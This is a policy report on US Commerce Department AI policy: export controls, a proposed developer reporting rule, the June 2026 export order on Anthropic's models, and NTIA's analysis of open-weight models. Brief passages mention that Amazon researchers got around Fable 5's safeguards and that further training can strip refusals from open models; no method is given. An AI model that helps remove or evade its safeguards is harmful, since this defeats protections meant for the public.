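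Graves's main example of effective export controls was Russia. He said restrictions after the invasion of Ukraine had left the Russian military so short of chips that it was taking them from dishwashers, refrigerators and electric breast pumps. That is evidence of disruption, but AI is harder to control than chips because someone can copy a model's weights over a network in hours, leaving no shipment for governments to inspect.

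By March 2024 Graves was putting more emphasis on speed. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the BIS Update*, he told exporters and officials at the bureau's annual conference that "the job will never be done" because innovation never stops. China would try to get around each new rule, so Commerce had to keep revising its controls. Constant revision is a sensible answer to changing technology, but it makes planning difficult for companies, since a chip designer may spend years on a product that a new threshold makes impossible to export.

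Graves's answer to that problem was partnership with industry. In a January 2024 speech to a new alliance of exporters, he called private companies a "critical partner" across all of Commerce's national security work and noted that industry experts sat on BIS's technical advisory committees (InsuranceNewsNet, *Commerce Deputy Secretary Graves Issues Remarks*, 2024). BIS sent its mandatory survey to AI companies 17 days later. Partnership and compulsion can coexist, since a company may prefer to share secrets under a law that protects them, but Graves did not explain how he thought they fit together.

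Graves came closest to discussing the trade-offs on 23 September 2024, two weeks after BIS proposed the reporting rule. He was speaking at *Seizing the Quantum Opportunity* (2024), a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He wanted the government to "pick and choose" technologies where controls would have the most effect and where trading partners had similar restrictions. He said Commerce would not compromise on national security but had to recognise that "economic security is also national security", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Seeking to Strike 'Balance' With Quantum Export Controls, Official Says*. He was talking about quantum technology, where he thought the United States was perhaps five or ten years ahead. His reasoning could apply to AI, but he didn't make that connection in the reported remarks.

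### *The Decisive Decade*

In his January speech, Graves promised a department-wide national security strategy "in the coming weeks", but the U.S. Department of Commerce did not release it, as *The Decisive Decade*, until late 2024. In the foreword he signed, Graves wrote that he had led a group of officials from across the department who received intelligence briefings on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. He had also reorganised Commerce's intelligence office. These are the clearest signs of his own part in the department's work on AI and security, although the rest of the strategy is a collective document.

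On AI, Commerce expected the AI Safety Institute's work to help prevent adversaries from misusing American technology, and said BIS was "accelerating efforts" to develop export controls. It also wanted to rebuild domestic chip production, noting that the United States made only 10 per cent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced ones.

The strategy was more cautious about export controls than Graves's speeches were. Commerce acknowledged that acting without allies could hurt American companies without improving security if a rival could buy the same goods elsewhere. Continued sales of less advanced technology could even discourage a rival from developing its own. A realistic aim was often to delay an adversary's military progress and make it more expensive. This modest goal is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast China would have advanced without the controls.

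Graves did not mention the proposed reporting rule for AI developers. Commerce mentioned Defense Production Act surveys only as a general tool for studying supply chains and the defense industry. A national security fact sheet that the department issued at about the same time covered chip controls and tests by the AI Safety Institute but also omitted the rule. Trump had won the election by then, and officials may have seen little point in promoting a proposal that he was likely to drop.

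Graves presented the strategy on 16 December 2024 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Emily Kilcrease, who directed its program on energy, economics and security, interviewed him, according to CNAS's *Virtual Event* (2024). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's official account, *Deputy Secretary Graves Spotlights Commerce Department's Growing National Security Role*, Graves called for continued coordination between the department, the rest of government and the private sector. The account doesn't mention AI reports, and its only passage related to chips or AI is a general goal of leading in critical technologies.

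The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which quotes Raimondo, Estevez and Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, but not Graves. He may have mentioned the rule in a conversation that has no published transcript, such as the hour-long podcast interview in the U.S. Naval War College's *Episode 15* (2025). His speeches give general reasons why a government might want such reports, but they are not evidence that he supported this rule.

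### Chip exports since Graves left

Commerce has kept revising its export controls, as Graves said it would have to, but it has loosened some of them. In January 2025, days before Graves left office, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Trump administration informally rescinded the rule, but older license requirements for companies headquartered in China stayed in force, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

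A year later BIS began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In July BIS announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive advanced chips there without a license.

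BIS took its next major step on 16 November 2026, when it issued a rule restricting remote access. The rule was meant to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting computing power from data centers in third countries.

### The order on Anthropic's models

Commerce applied export controls directly to AI models on 12 June 2026, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The restriction included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even when the technology never leaves the country. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued it had to switch off Fable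 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic said the export control order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce first allowed release to specific trusted partners. By 1 July it had lifted the controls entirely, after BIS reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

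The reporting rule might not have given officials earlier warning of the flaw, since it focused on developers' own tests and an outside company found this one. But it would have given them regular contact with the developer and a record of its safeguards. Without that contact and record, Commerce still had a much more drastic power, which it used on a single company without a public rulemaking.

### Proposals for a regulator inside Commerce

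Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that could give Commerce clearer authority over AI developers, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). By contrast, BIS's 2024 rule would only have let it collect information. A new law would also avoid the argument over section 705, because the regulator's powers would come directly from Congress.

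Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Representative Scott Franklin, a fellow Republican, and with support from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its requirements, including independent audits and incident reports, varied with the developer's size, and it aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's later version, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place. It sets no binding federal safety standards.

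Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though a company can train a major model in a few weeks.

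## What did Commerce conclude about open-weight models?

In July 2024 Commerce advised Biden that the government should not yet restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The advice came in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which found too little evidence that publishing the weights of large models did enough extra harm to justify limits. It recommended that the government look for such evidence and be ready to act on it. Graves does not appear to have commented publicly on the report.

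### Why the order singled out open weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can filter users' requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up those powers. NTIA's example was the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

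Safeguards are also easier to remove from published models. With some further training, a user can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests and then share the altered copy. People also trick closed models with cleverly worded prompts, but the company can watch for that and respond.

When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could switch off Fable 5. If it had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working.

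That loss of control also makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and a small firm can adapt one without paying to train its own. Without open weights, academics often have no close access to models at all. According to NTIA, Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

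### How NTIA gathered its evidence

NTIA accepted public comments from 21 February to 27 March, received 332, and held two public events (NTIA, 2024). Raimondo also moderated a discussion with AI developers, civil society groups and academics, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models*.

Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, described two early lessons in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The first was that officials had to compare open-weight models with closed ones and with information already available. The second was that models fall along a "gradient of openness" rather than being simply open or closed (Davidson, 2024, *National Security and Open Weight Models*). A developer might, for example, give the weights to vetted researchers first and to everyone else months later.

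### The marginal-risk test

The first lesson became the basis of the report. NTIA looked at marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what already exists. A risk had to meet three conditions:

- it is greater for a large open-weight model than for a closed one;
- it is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

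NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. The comparison with earlier releases matters most for bans, because a ban cannot remove a model from circulation once it has already been released.

NTIA's evidence on political deepfakes (faked recordings of politicians) shows how the test works. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The caller had used a closed voice-cloning model, so open weights were not needed for this kind of deception. Most of the open models that could make political deepfakes had fewer than 10 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition. These models were also already public, so a ban on new, larger ones would have achieved little. NTIA concluded that large open-weight models might not make the problem substantially worse, though the risk could grow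 as they improved.

Applying the same test to AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, NTIA found that open models did add to the risk, because they let people produce more material than platforms and police could handle. But the models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's examples, has 860 million parameters. The clearest harm in the report therefore came from models outside its scope, and limits on large models would not have applied to them.

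Another weakness of comparing each model with earlier releases is that every new model can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk grows considerably. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another, but the test has no way of adding up small increases.

### Why the evidence fell short

The table gives the main risks and benefits NTIA considered.

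| Area | Possible added risk | Possible added benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Non-experts get help with weapons or cyberattacks from models without safeguards | Defenders can adapt models privately, and outsiders can find flaws |
| Geopolitics | Rivals use American models for military work and avoid some of the effect of chip controls | Other countries build on American models instead of rivals' models |
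| Society | Abusive images, disinformation and discrimination spread more easily | More people can test for bias or adapt models for health care and conservation |
| Competition and research | The market looks more varied than it is, because a few companies still control the chips and skilled staff | Small firms and universities can build on models they could not afford to train |

NTIA said it could not tell whether the risks outweighed the benefits, either overall or within each area. It found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people make weapons more than the internet did. Anyone making a biological or chemical weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA thought the biggest near-term danger in cyberattacks might be more convincing phishing messages, but many hacking tools were already free.

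Researchers had mostly studied models after their release. Such studies can show what existing models do, but they provide little evidence about a more capable model that hasn't been released. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting such a model might therefore appear only when it was too late to do so.

Commerce concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted, or rule out that they might be in the future. In practice, this favored developers, who could go on publishing models while the government looked for proof. NTIA defended the position by arguing that restrictions would slow safety research, could push investment and talent abroad, and would cut off much of the evidence the government needed.

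### What the government was supposed to monitor

NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and either leaving developers alone or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, with some support for open models through research funding and possibly subsidies.

Officials would first collect evidence, including from audits of the most advanced closed models. The government could make these audits compulsory where the law allowed. Closed models mattered because open ones were likely to match them within months or years. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model developed a dangerous capability, officials would have roughly that long to act before an open model could have it too.

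They would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. In an appendix, NTIA sketched how this might work for a malicious person trying to build a weapon with a model's help. The two indicators were how much training the person would still need, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials were to get.

If the task still required a doctorate and the law tightly controlled the materials, officials would do nothing. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from an unregulated specialty supplier, they would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If an average person could do it, they would restrict the models even if the materials were tightly controlled.

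The thresholds were illustrations, and NTIA left subject experts to set the actual ones. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and it did not examine in detail which laws would permit a restriction. Officials could therefore have seen a threshold crossed and then needed months to work out whether they had the power to act.

### Too late, or a first step towards a ban?

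Critics who favor earlier limits can cite NTIA's own reasoning that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. A government that waits for proof of harm may therefore get it only when the harm is already permanent. NTIA's answer was to use closed models as an early warning. This is sensible, but it works only if officials learn about new capabilities promptly and can act before open developers catch up.

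Supporters of open models, by contrast, worry that small developers can least afford audits and disclosures. They also worry that once an agency has a list of thresholds, some of which call for restricting weights, it can impose a restriction much more easily. NTIA replied that a ban on sharing weights should require significant evidence, and that officials should consider other measures, such as better content moderation or controls on laboratory materials. Monitoring could even protect open developers, because a government with no evidence might respond to a serious incident with a much broader ban.

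Some commenters also told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

### Who spoke for Commerce

In the announcement by NTIA (2024), Raimondo called the report "a roadmap for responsible AI innovation and American leadership". Davidson said it recognised the importance of open systems while calling for "more active monitoring of risks" from the largest models. Fortune (2024) also published an Associated Press interview with Davidson.

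Davidson had taken a similar position when Biden signed the order. According to the Department of Commerce, he said open-source systems could make AI available to startups, researchers and individuals, but posed "unique risks in terms of potential misuse and harm". On the order's first anniversary, the department issued a statement that listed the report among its achievements and quoted only Raimondo.

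### Policy since 2024

It is unclear whether any agency ever built NTIA's set of risks, indicators and thresholds. Trump revoked the order less than six months after the report came out, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NTIA the different job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), leaves the decision to publish weights to developers and says the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". It also gives the former AI Safety Institute a much narrower question than NTIA's, asking it to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

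Policy on open weights changed less between the two administrations than their rhetoric suggests. Neither restricted open weights, and both wanted to expand a national program that gives researchers access to computing power. The main difference was that Trump's plan promoted open models without NTIA's system for deciding when to stop promoting them.

By July 2026 the argument over open-weight models was mostly about China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using distillation, or training on another model's answers, to build its open-weight model Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models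 without dangerous capabilities "a public good" but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter opposing further restrictions. Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions suit their businesses, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

The White House departed from NTIA's advice on testing. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that only closed American models with leading hacking abilities would go through the government's voluntary tests before release. NTIA had wanted to test closed models as an early warning, but it had also recommended testing some open models before publication. For an open model, the tests before publication matter most because nobody can withdraw the model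 afterward. The White House had no plans to publish the testing framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

### How close are open models to the best closed ones?

In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index of ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and two other leading closed models at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot has since published the model's weights. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Newer closed models or a revised index could explain the wider gap.

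The gap also depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published these percentages when it released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December.

| Model | Weights | Amazon's private coding test | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
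| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |

On DeepSWE, Kimi and Ergo beat both closed models. On Amazon's private test, Ergo trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points, Kimi by 27, and Mistral Large 4 by 46. Amazon kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training, which makes them a better guide to unfamiliar work, but they come from Amazon's own businesses and may favor its model. These tests show how quickly open models are catching up in general, but not how dangerous they are, because none of them measures help with weapons.

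In 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. It also warned that risks would persist if the United States restricted the publication of weights and other countries did not adopt similar restrictions. The strongest open model on two of the three tests in Amazon's comparison now comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that American restrictions would not have stopped from publishing its weights.

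Governments may still have some influence over who uses the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold. Most users will therefore need a data center, which officials can regulate. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

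However, policymakers seem to have little time to act. EconoTimes reported that Kimi reached a level previously associated with a closed American model within 93 days. BIS still hadn't finished its reporting rule when Trump was inaugurated, 133 days after proposing it.
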